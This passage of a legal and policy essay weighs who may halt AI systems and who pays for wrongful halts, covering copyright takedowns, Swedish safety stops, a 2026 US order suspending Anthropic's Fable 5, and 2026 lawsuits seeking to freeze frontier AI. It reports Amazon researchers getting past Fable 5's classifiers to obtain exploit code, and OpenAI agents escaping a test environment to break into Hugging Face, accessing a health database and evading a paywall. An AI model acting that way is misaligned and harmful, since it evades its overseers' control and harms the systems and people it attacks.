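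*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, is the best-known study of how copyright takedowns work. It examined a random sample of 1,826 requests from more than 108 million that a public archive had collected over six months in 2013. Automated systems had sent most of them, nearly all to Google's web search. The researchers read each request and compared it, where they could, with the page it targeted. In 4.2 percent of cases, the page plainly did not match the work the sender claimed to own, which would mean about 4.5 million such requests in the whole collection. The study also found clear questions about the validity of 28.4 percent of requests, for instance because the notice described the work too vaguely or the use might have been legal.

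A questionable notice may still be right, because a sender can describe a film badly but link to a pirated copy of it. No court ruled on any of the 1,826 requests. The 4.2 percent figure is therefore the safer measure of error.

The researchers also sampled notices sent to Google's image search, where more of the senders were individuals and small businesses. About 70 percent of these notices were questionable, but one person had sent more than half of the sample. Without that person's notices, the questionable share fell to a little over a third. When anyone may use a stop right, one determined user can account for much of the misuse. Counter-notices did little to correct the errors, since many of the websites in the study said they received few or none.

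Newer evidence comes mainly from the companies that receive the notices. YouTube's first *Copyright Transparency Report*, covering the first half of 2021, classed removal requests as abusive for about 8 percent of the videos reported through its public web form. In November 2023 Google sued two men it believed lived in Vietnam, alleging in a California court that they had used at least 65 accounts to send false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, many belonging to the men's competitors. A rival shop can gain a good deal from a wrongful takedown in the weeks before Christmas.

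### Why the sender almost never pays

Section 512(f) of the statute does provide for compensation. Anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes copyright must pay the resulting damages, including legal fees. But it is difficult to prove what the sender knew.

In 2007 Stephanie Lenz put a 29-second video on YouTube of her small son dancing in the kitchen while a Prince song played. Universal Music, which managed the song's copyright, had the video removed. Lenz objected, and YouTube restored it about six weeks after taking it down. She then sued Universal under section 512(f), arguing that her video was a fair use, meaning one that American law allows without the copyright holder's permission.

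A federal appeals court ruled in *Lenz v. Universal* in 2015 that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a takedown notice. But the court also held that an owner who considered it and sincerely believed the use was unlawful would not be liable, even if that belief was unreasonable. It allowed Lenz to seek nominal damages, a token sum for someone who cannot prove a financial loss. The two sides settled in 2018, eleven years after she posted the disputed video.

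This is close to the bad-faith test, and it is even more lenient to the stopper than the rule on English ship arrests, where gross negligence can be enough for liability. A sender who doesn't check carefully is less likely to be held liable than one who checks, finds a problem and sends the notice anyway.

Senders of takedown notices occasionally lose in court. Diebold, a maker of voting machines, paid $125,000 in 2004 after a court found that it had misused takedown notices against students who published internal emails about flaws in its machines. In 2015 a court awarded about $25,000, mostly legal fees, against a man who had used a false notice to remove a blogger's interview with him and who did not defend the case. Few people will spend $20,000 on lawyers over a wrongly removed holiday video when the damages would cover only a few hours' inconvenience.

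Even a modest charge for mistakes might lead senders to check their notices. Suppose a company sends a million automated notices, of which 4.2 percent are plainly wrong, and a person could catch every such error by spending a dollar's worth of time on each notice (an invented figure). Checking would cost $1 million and prevent 42,000 mistakes. Section 512(f) gives the company no financial reason to check, because it owes nothing for an honest mistake. If it owed $25 for every plain mistake, it would owe $1.05 million in total, and checking would be cheaper. For many of the people affected, $25 is far less than full compensation.

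### What restrains people instead

The two systems differ in nearly every respect apart from the lack of payment:

| | Swedish safety stop | Copyright takedown |
|---|---|---|
| **Who may use it** | A representative whom a union or the employees chose | Anyone who claims to act for a copyright owner |
| **What justifies it** | Immediate and serious danger that the employer will not fix at once | A sincere belief that the use is unauthorised |
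| **Who reviews it** | The Work Environment Authority | Often nobody, unless the uploader objects |
| **What a mistake costs the stopper** | Trouble with managers and colleagues | Usually nothing |

The two countries differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. YouTube offers a better comparison because it runs several removal tools under the same copyright law. One is a public form, and others are open only to copyright owners YouTube has approved. In its 2021 report, abuse was more than thirty times as common on the public form. Approval keeps out some dishonest users, and those it lets in can lose their access. Approved owners also tend to be large companies with trained staff, so some of the gap probably reflects skill. The comparison is still the best available evidence that choosing who holds a free stop right makes a large difference.

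The narrow trigger helps in Sweden because it gives the inspector a definite question. An inspector can see whether a machine's guard is missing. It is much harder to decide whether a home video is fair use, and an automated system that matches songs cannot do so. The Swedish trigger also excludes a great deal because it protects only employees. A representative who thought the mill's product would poison customers could not use section 7 to stop it.

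A public body can review every stop only if there are few of them. The 108 million requests in the 2013 archive came in at almost 600,000 a day, too many for any public body to examine. An inspectorate can handle about 500 disputes a year. Section 7 sets no deadline for the Authority's decision, so the length of a stop depends on how soon an inspector can deal with it. If Sweden let everyone in the country stop work, it would lose the benefit of choosing who holds that power, and probably the prompt review as well.

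The harm to a representative's reputation is real but harder to measure. For its 2024 report, the Authority had a polling company hold focus groups with 54 people from unions and employers' organisations. Those from LO's unions said that fear of falling out with managers and colleagues kept people from becoming representatives. Others might see a representative as a troublemaker, which is alarming for someone on a temporary contract. The groups were discussing taking on the role rather than stopping work, but a worker who fears being thought difficult for holding the post will presumably also hesitate to shut down a production line. Representatives can suffer this harm even when they were right to stop work, whereas they would owe compensation only for wrongful halts.

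### Is it just their own workplace?

Perhaps none of these safeguards matters much, and representatives hold back simply because they would be stopping their own workplace. If the mill loses a customer, they may lose their jobs. A nonprofit that halted an AI developer would not have this reason to hold back, so the Swedish record would be a poor guide to its behavior.

Misuse of railway alarms suggests that sharing the delay is not enough to deter needless stops, since passengers who pull an alarm are on the train they hold up. Britain has long fined people for pulling alarms needlessly, and Perez quotes a 1933 notice threatening a £5 penalty. The maximum is now £1,000, according to the Gazette (2019), a local newspaper. One operator, Greater Anglia, still counted 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused about 4,100 minutes of delay. Some of the people responsible had fallen asleep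 and missed their stop. The East Anglian Daily Times reported another 89 activations between April and early September 2021. Most were malicious, but 13 percent came from passengers who wanted help.

The alarms don't rule out the explanation, though, because a prankster loses only twenty minutes, while a mill worker could lose a livelihood. YouTube's approved copyright owners are better evidence. They lose nothing when someone else's video is taken down, yet they abuse the system far less than the general public does. Selection and the threat of losing access can evidently restrain people who have no stake in what they stop.

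Sweden's regional representatives could provide a direct test of whether concern for their own jobs restrains local representatives. Regional representatives have the same power to stop work, but their wages come from the union. If job concerns do restrain local representatives, regional ones should call many more stops for each dangerous situation they meet. Comparing stops per person would not be enough, because a regional representative sees many workplaces, often small ones with little organised safety work. The count of 1,000 disputed stops does not separate the two groups.

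Some indirect evidence suggests that the outsiders have behaved well. Daver reports that three government inquiries since 2007 have supported letting regional representatives into more workplaces, and that the most recent, in 2022, found the system cost-effective and greatly beneficial to society. An inquiry would be unlikely to say so if the representatives were halting work without good reason. Parliament has nevertheless repeatedly voted down the change. Regional representatives may still enter only workplaces where the union has members and there is no safety committee, which keeps them out of thousands of others.

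Like a regional representative, an outside AI evaluator would not get its wages from the company it inspects, but it might need that company to grant it access. If the developer could choose a different evaluator next time, an evaluator could lose future work by calling a halt, so it might stay silent even when it had good evidence. Swedish law avoids that problem by letting the union or the employees choose the representative, and by making employers who obstruct one pay damages.

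## When a government orders the halt: Anthropic's models in June 2026

A private evaluator may depend on a developer for access or future work, but a government does not, and it can afford to compensate developers for wrongful halts. In June 2026, an order from the US government took Anthropic's two most capable models offline for 19 days. The government appears not to have compensated anyone for the interruption, and no court ruled on whether the order was justified.

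### Nineteen days

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Both were the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests likely to help an attacker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon got past these safeguards and prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

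Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power, had evidence but no authority to stop the model. The Commerce Department acted instead, in a letter that Anthropic received at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The letter barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

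The two sides disagreed about how serious the finding was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. The day before, Anthropic had argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method was narrow and had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It complained that the letter gave no details of the danger, and warned that the same standard would stop nearly every new model from every leading developer. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

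Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

### Was the halt wrongful?

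If a halt is wrongful whenever the model was safe, Anthropic has a good case that this one was wrongful. It reports that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. It also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic, which lost its product to the order, ran those tests and described the results. The government could answer that it lifted the order only after getting a better classifier, which it might not have got so quickly by asking.

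The reasonable-grounds test depends on what officials knew on 12 June. They had a specific demonstration from a credible company, which is far more than the collider's opponents had. They could also have checked whether other models did the same thing, since Anthropic published such a comparison that evening. Fable 5 ran on Anthropic's own servers, so waiting over the weekend would have risked less than it would for a model whose published weights people were downloading. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to do so.

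Under a bad-faith test, the government's other dispute with Anthropic would be relevant. In February the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California later ruled that the label was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the administration and not a response to a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. The ruling shows that a government, like a rival firm, may have reasons other than safety for hurting a developer. A different department issued the June order, however, so the ruling does not prove that the order was also retaliation.

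### What it cost

Anthropic does not appear to have published how much it lost in sales. It warned in its share prospectus that similar orders could recur and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Fable 5 cost $50 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), while Anthropic's next-best line, Opus, cost $25. Anthropic therefore lost revenue even from customers who stayed, because those who switched to Opus for 19 days paid half as much for the same amount of text.

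Those prices come from FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), which also estimated the longer-term damage. Its forecast of Anthropic's annual sales rate in May 2027 stayed at about $93 billion. Its pessimistic estimate of the company's market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the controls ended. These are one forecaster's judgments, but they suggest that a halt of under three weeks did little lasting harm to a company with other products to sell. A start-up with a single model might have fared much worse.

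The halt also hurt Anthropic's customers. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Anthropic did not join the suit. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美政府限Anthropic AI模型外國存取 法務科技商提告爭權益* (2026), Legion's developers in Canada had lost access, and the company argued that it could not later regain the competitive lead it was losing.

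Legion had a serious argument that the order was unlawful. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that such letters usually concern sales to particular buyers, such as Chinese purchasers of chip-making equipment, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that anything was exported at all, because someone who prompts Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model's weights or code. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis plausible, but noted that in January the House had felt it necessary to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access.

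No judge settled the question, because Legion dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). If Legion had continued, a court might well have dismissed the case. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed a similar dispute over arms-export licences once the State Department ended its policy of refusing them.

A claim for compensation would have survived the end of the halt, because the loss remains. This is an argument for compensation even when the developer can easily absorb the loss, because a claim gives a court a reason to decide whether a short halt was justified. Without such a claim, officials can issue a doubtful order, lift it before a judge rules, and do the same again.

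### Whether American law would make the government pay

A claim by Anthropic for its losses would probably have failed. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency, a court can set aside an unlawful order but cannot award damages. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from review under that act. The Federal Tort Claims Act does allow damages for officials' negligence, but it excludes decisions that involve policy discretion, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". An order based on a judgment about national security would almost certainly fall within that exclusion.

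A claim under the Constitution's ban on taking private property without just compensation is more promising, but still weak. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Courts look at the size of the loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the nature of the government's action. Anthropic's loss from nineteen days without two of its models would be small compared with the value of its business. The company would also have to show that it had a property right to serve foreign customers. In *Mitchell Arms* (1993), a federal appeals court refused to compensate a gun importer after the government withdrew its import permits, because the importer had never had a right to import the guns free of government control.

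Legion's position was weaker still. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, so a customer, Omnia, lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that Omnia was owed nothing, because the government had taken the steel but only frustrated the contract. A company that loses access to an AI model because of an order to the developer is in much the same position.

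### A court victory in the Gulf

The firms that challenged the 2010 moratorium on deepwater drilling did get a quick ruling. The Interior Department ordered the six-month halt on 28 May, five weeks after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply ships for the rigs, sued with several other companies. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the order in *Hornbeck v. Salazar*. He found that the department had not explained why one rig's failure meant that all the others were an immediate danger. The department had also implied that independent engineers endorsed the moratorium, when they had reviewed only the safety recommendations.

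Three weeks later the department withdrew the order and issued a new one with much the same effect, which lasted until October. Feldman held the department in contempt and awarded Hornbeck more than $500,000 in legal fees. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2012 because the injunction had only forbidden the department to enforce the first order.

Hornbeck won its injunction within a month but recovered neither its lost business nor its legal fees. The wider losses, including the rigs that left the Gulf and the bankruptcies Perez describes, outlasted the moratorium. BP, which owned most of the failed well, set aside $100 million for rig workers who lost their jobs because of the halt, but the government did not contribute.

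The department had stronger reasons to act than this account may suggest, because oil was still pouring into the Gulf when Feldman ruled and nobody yet knew whether other rigs had the same faults. But the case shows that an injunction does little to protect a halted business if the agency can issue a new order and owes nothing for the time lost under the old one.

### Rules for the next halt

Few governments have written rules for stopping an AI system. None of the forty governance instruments Perez surveyed, including the seven with binding stop requirements, fully explains how to coordinate a halt, what evidence to preserve or when the system may restart. During the June halt, Anthropic and the government had to work out the conditions for restarting.

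Perez also studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models from different developers classified about 1,400 reported incidents, of which 1,213 were usable. In roughly 80 percent, nobody stopped the system. When a stop had been possible, cases of economic and informational harm usually lacked the legal or institutional authority for it, while cases involving physical harm or AI agents usually lacked the technical means. A stop right would help only where authority was missing. The study cannot show whether needless halts are rare, because a database of harmful incidents leaves out harmless systems that somebody stopped by mistake.

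Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a formal power to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission may fine a provider that refuses. The Commission can first open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider may offer safety measures that the Commission then makes binding. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model but cannot halt one. The article sets no timetable for a decision and provides no compensation.

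In the United States, the proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown directly, whereas a state attorney general has to ask a court. The Secretary could act only after a "covered incident" had happened outside testing. These incidents include a system killing at least ten people or causing at least $100 million of damage through unintended behaviour. They also include a system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing goals its developer did not intend.

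Amazon's finding probably would not have qualified, since it came from a test and nobody had been harmed. The bill would also do little about the Monday release. It covers companies that offer a model through a hosted or similar service and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and a shutdown order cannot recall weights already downloaded.

The bill's text does not provide compensation for a mistaken order. Disobeying an order could cost a developer up to $20 million a day, but a developer that obeyed and later won would regain only its permission to operate. A request for reconsideration counts as refused if the Secretary doesn't respond within five days. The developer has 60 days to ask a court for review, but the court has no deadline to rule. The bill gives outside evaluators and residents no formal way to ask for a halt or submit evidence. The Secretary would consult other officials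 and receive incident reports from developers.

### Should the state pay for its mistakes?

In theory, paying for wrongful halts works better for a government than for a private laboratory. A government is supposed to count harm to all its citizens, so it would order the $10 million halt that a laboratory bearing one percent of the harm had reason to avoid. If the chance of the billion-dollar disaster were one in 1,000 instead of one in ten, the government would compare $1 million of expected harm with almost $10 million in expected compensation, and would not order the halt. A government that pays no compensation has no financial reason to hold back in either case.

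The officials who decide may not see it that way. They would get little credit for preventing a disaster, while everyone could see a large payment to an AI company. If the money came from their own agency's budget, one wrongful halt of a leading model might use up years of a small safety office's funding. An official in that position could reasonably wait for more evidence until it was too late.

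European judges have relied on this worry to limit what the Commission pays. In 1999 the Commission blocked the travel company Airtours from buying its competitor First Choice. An EU court annulled the decision in 2002 because the Commission had not proved its case, but refused Airtours damages in 2008. The Commission is liable only for sufficiently serious breaches of the law, and the court thought that making it pay for ordinary mistakes could inhibit its work. A developer seeking damages for a mistaken recall under Article 93 would also have to prove a sufficiently serious breach.

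Court judgments against the US government usually come out of a general Treasury fund, so the agency responsible may hardly notice the cost. That makes officials less afraid to order a halt but also less careful, which weakens the argument that having to pay compensation disciplines them.

Compensation may still encourage developers to report incidents. Governments often pay farmers for animals destroyed to contain a disease, partly so that farmers will report it. Under the Kill Switch Act, a developer would have to report a covered incident within 15 days, and its report could lead to an uncompensated shutdown. A developer that was unsure whether an incident was covered would therefore have a reason to decide that it was not. But farmers usually get paid whether or not the disease was their fault, and paying developers on the same terms would reward those that released dangerous models.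 Paying only for wrongful halts would avoid this, but it would not encourage developers to report models they knew were dangerous.

A duty to pay compensation could also push officials towards informal pressure if it covered only formal orders. In the same month as the Anthropic order, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. It complied under protest, and Perez notes that the delay rested on voluntary agreements. A company that agrees to wait has no order to challenge, so it couldn't claim compensation for a wrongful halt, even if it agreed because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

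## The 2026 lawsuits to halt AI development

Nonprofits and state attorneys general have to ask a judge to stop a developer, because they cannot send it an export-control letter. Several did in 2026, but none had obtained a halt by mid-November.

### What the four nonprofits want stopped

Four nonprofits that work on online safety and consumer protection filed the broadest suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November: Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names as defendants Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, OpenAI's foundation and two SpaceX companies that develop AI.

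*Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want two prohibitions. The first would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on 12 November. The second would bar them from letting AI systems autonomously run or direct research into more capable ones. *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the same two bans. Existing products could stay on sale, so customers would not lose access as they did when Fable 5 went offline.

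A judge would find the first ban hard to apply. A new model may be better than its predecessor at chemistry and worse at writing code, so the order would have to specify which tests count. It would also have to specify whether a company's best systems include models it has trained but not released. If they do, a company with a powerful unreleased model could still release it.

It is also unclear when the freeze would end. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* (2026) reports that the groups want it to last until safety guardrails and public accountability are in place. Someone would have to decide when those conditions were met, and people who disagree about the danger will probably disagree about that too.

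Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

1. recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems;
2. developing artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, which would surpass them;
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
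4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The evidence is strongest for the hacking. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and the company noticed only days later. OpenAI has acknowledged the attack, and outside researchers have investigated it. The plaintiffs also cite an attempted attack on a university library in New Mexico, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got round a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia.

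However, all five of those incidents involve OpenAI or Anthropic. The case against Google, Meta and SpaceX in the complaint's opening pages relies on what the companies and their leaders have said about the technology. A judge could restrain OpenAI and Anthropic but find too little evidence against the other three.

The companies' own warnings fill much of the introduction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. A Google DeepMind paper said that artificial general intelligence might arrive by 2030 and could permanently destroy humanity. Walter Wagner lost his collider case partly because his fear was speculative, and CERN's scientists denied any danger. The AI developers will find it harder to call a fear speculative when they have voiced it themselves.

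But a forecast about the future of AI does not show that the next model is dangerous. Amodei's 25 percent estimate covers many ways for things to go badly over many years, and is not based on a flaw in any particular system. The plaintiffs may get more help from Anthropic's statement to investors in November that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry might be able to underwrite. If so, victims could not count on collecting damages afterwards, which is the main argument for stopping a dangerous activity in advance.

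### Finding a law that forbids it

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A company that breaks another statute in the course of business also violates this law, because the practice counts as "unlawful."

That works best for the hacking. Computer-crime laws forbid knowingly entering someone else's computer without permission. The companies could reply that no employee knew what the agents were doing. A court would then have to decide whether it is enough that a company knew its agents sometimes did such things and kept running them.

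A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. No California statute forbids self-improving AI or the pursuit of superintelligence, so the companies can argue that legislators considered these risks and chose to regulate the work rather than ban it.

The plaintiffs can fall back on arguing that the conduct is "unfair", but California's appeals courts disagree about what that means in consumer cases. Some require a link to a policy already declared in a statute or regulation. Others weigh the usefulness of the practice against its harm. A judge who took the second approach would have to weigh the benefits of more capable AI against a disputed chance of disaster, much as Posner tried to do for the collider on Long Island.

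The nonprofits also argue that the companies have created a public nuisance, the same claim that closed the feedlot beside Sun City. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the claim rests on both past incidents and possible future harm.

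The past incidents are a better basis for a nuisance claim because, like the cattle smell in the Sun City case, they have already happened. But they support a narrower order than the one the nonprofits want. A judge could require the companies to keep their agents off the open internet during tests, or to report an escape within hours, and still let them train better models. Hetzscholdt similarly finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but the case for this injunction considerably harder to make.

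California judges may also decline an unfair-competition claim that would require them to set complex economic policy. Judge Gillmor lacked jurisdiction over the collider case, but she too thought the argument should be settled through politics. As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling in the nonprofits' case, and no defendant had filed a response.

### Who may sue, and with what security

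Until 2004, almost anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on the public's behalf. Voters ended that with Proposition 64, after complaints that lawyers were using the law to extract settlements from small businesses. A private plaintiff can now sue only if it has lost money or property because of the practice it challenges.

The four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms these models threaten. California's supreme court accepted that kind of loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. Money spent on the lawsuit does not count, so the groups will need records of work they did for reasons other than the lawsuit, and perhaps records connecting that work to each company.

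The choice of a state court matters because federal limits on standing do not bind California's courts. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that spending money to oppose an abortion pill did not give doctors standing to sue over it. If the nonprofits' argument succeeds, an organisation could challenge an AI developer without having a member who lives beside the developer's data centre.

To halt development before trial, the plaintiffs would need a preliminary injunction, and California's test for one favours them more than the test in *Winter* does. Judges weigh the plaintiffs' chance of success and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and a stronger case on one can make up for a weaker case on the other. This is close to Posner's formula, though the plaintiffs must have at least some possibility of winning.

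They would then have to post security. Under section 529 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, a judge who grants a preliminary injunction must require an undertaking. The undertaking pays out, up to a stated amount, if the court finally decides that the applicant was not entitled to the order. This is the strictest test of a wrongful halt. The section exempts public bodies but not nonprofits.

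A judge can waive the undertaking for someone who is too poor to provide it and cannot find a surety. An established national organisation such as Public Citizen would probably struggle to qualify. The judge might set a low amount instead, but in *ABBA Rubber v. Seaquist* (1991) a California appeals court rejected a $1,000 undertaking as too small for the losses the defendants were likely to suffer.

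A realistic undertaking would be very large. If a freeze cost Anthropic only 1 percent of the $93 billion a year in sales that FutureSearch forecast, it would lose about $930 million in a year. An undertaking to cover a tenth of that loss would be $93 million, and Anthropic is only one of five developers.

The plaintiffs could avoid this by waiting for a final judgment, which normally requires no such undertaking. But the order they want would cap capability at its level on 12 November 2026. If they won two years later, the companies would presumably have to withdraw every better model released since then. That would be far more disruptive than a freeze now, so a judge would have good reason to choose a later date for the cap.

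### Florida's motion against OpenAI

A state attorney general can sue without showing a personal loss. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state alleges deceptive trade practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 for each violation.

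The two sides first fought over which court should hear the case. Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026) reports that in July the state asked for the case to be sent back from federal court and called OpenAI's arguments for keeping it there "frivolous". By September the case was back before the state court in Highlands County, after a dispute over jurisdiction that had taken up the summer.

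On 28 September Uthmeier asked that court for a temporary injunction, Florida's term for a preliminary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes Uthmeier's requests. One would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The others, which concern the existing product, would keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, restrict the collection of children's data, forbid false claims about safety, and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

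Florida's evidence about new models consists largely of incidents that the nonprofits later cited too, including the Hugging Face attack and the intrusion in Australia. Florida also cited an attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes code, and a news report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) notes that the incidents vary in severity and that most of those investigated so far are not known to have done real-world harm.

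Florida's request to halt new models doesn't match the rest of its lawsuit well. The state sued over how OpenAI designed and sold ChatGPT, and particularly over harm to young people. Keeping children off the service would address that harm directly, but barring OpenAI from training its next model would not, unless the state can show that OpenAI misled Floridians about its ability to control such models. A judge could refuse to halt new models and still grant most of the state's other requests.

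Florida's most unusual argument is that OpenAI and Altman had already endorsed a slowdown and, in the motion's words, "asked the government to tie them to the mast". The phrase alludes to the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Supporting a general slowdown is consistent with opposing Florida's order. Suppose two developers each gain 10 if both slow down and gain nothing if neither does, but a developer that slows down alone loses 20 to the other. Each can sincerely want a rule that binds both but will fight an order that binds only itself. Support for a general slowdown is some evidence that the risk is real, but not consent to Florida's order. The San Francisco suit partly meets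 this objection by naming five developers, although it leaves out their competitors abroad.

By then OpenAI had reportedly paused training on its most capable models and said it would resume only once it had additional safeguards and improvements in alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. Florida's motion probably did not cause the pause, because Walker and Lotz wrote on the day of the motion that OpenAI had "recently announced" the pause. The lawsuit and the publicity about the incidents may have contributed.

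OpenAI can argue that its pause makes an order unnecessary. Florida can answer that without an order, OpenAI decides when to resume. Because of the pause, an order would also burden OpenAI less than usual, since it would stop little work that the company still planned to do.

Florida's rules of civil procedure normally require a bond for a temporary injunction, but when the applicant is the state, the judge may waive it after considering the public interest. If the judge did so, OpenAI would have no bond to claim against. Claims Journal, citing court records, reported in mid-November that the state's motion was still pending more than six weeks after filing.

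Eight more states sued OpenAI in courts around the country in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached people to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. There is no agreed test for such alignment, so the condition could amount to a ban in practice.

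### The lawsuit against slowing down

On 21 September, a week before Florida's motion, AI users were in court with the opposite complaint, that developers had agreed to slow down. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that users in Florida and California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of restraining competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", or slow down together. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the alleged victims include paying subscribers. Subscribers presumably get slower improvements for the same price.

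The case may depend on whether the companies agreed to anything. Four firms that separately announce the same opinion have not necessarily made a deal, and OpenAI's pause would be lawful if it made the decision alone. If there was a deal, safety may be a poor defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court said such arguments should be made to Congress.

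Developers therefore face a legal risk if they slow down together and a commercial one if they slow down alone. A court order covering all of them would reduce both risks, since a company that obeys an injunction is not conspiring with its rivals. Florida's remark about the mast is perhaps best read as suggesting that some developers might privately welcome such an order. Settling with the nonprofits by promising a joint slowdown would be riskier for the companies, because the users could call it another agreement among rivals.

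The antitrust suit also offers users a chance at compensation that they lack under other kinds of halt, because American antitrust law lets successful plaintiffs recover three times their loss. Legion LegalTech, the company that lost access to Fable 5, had little prospect of compensation from the government. If both doctrines held, a user could collect triple damages for a slowdown that the developers agreed on but nothing if the government ordered the same slowdown.

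### Consumer bodies in Europe

Europe's best-known attempt came a year earlier and concerned privacy. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would start training AI on adult EU users' public Facebook and Instagram posts on 27 May. The consumer centre of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, asked Cologne's higher regional court for an interim order to stop the training, arguing that data would be difficult to get back once it had gone into a model.

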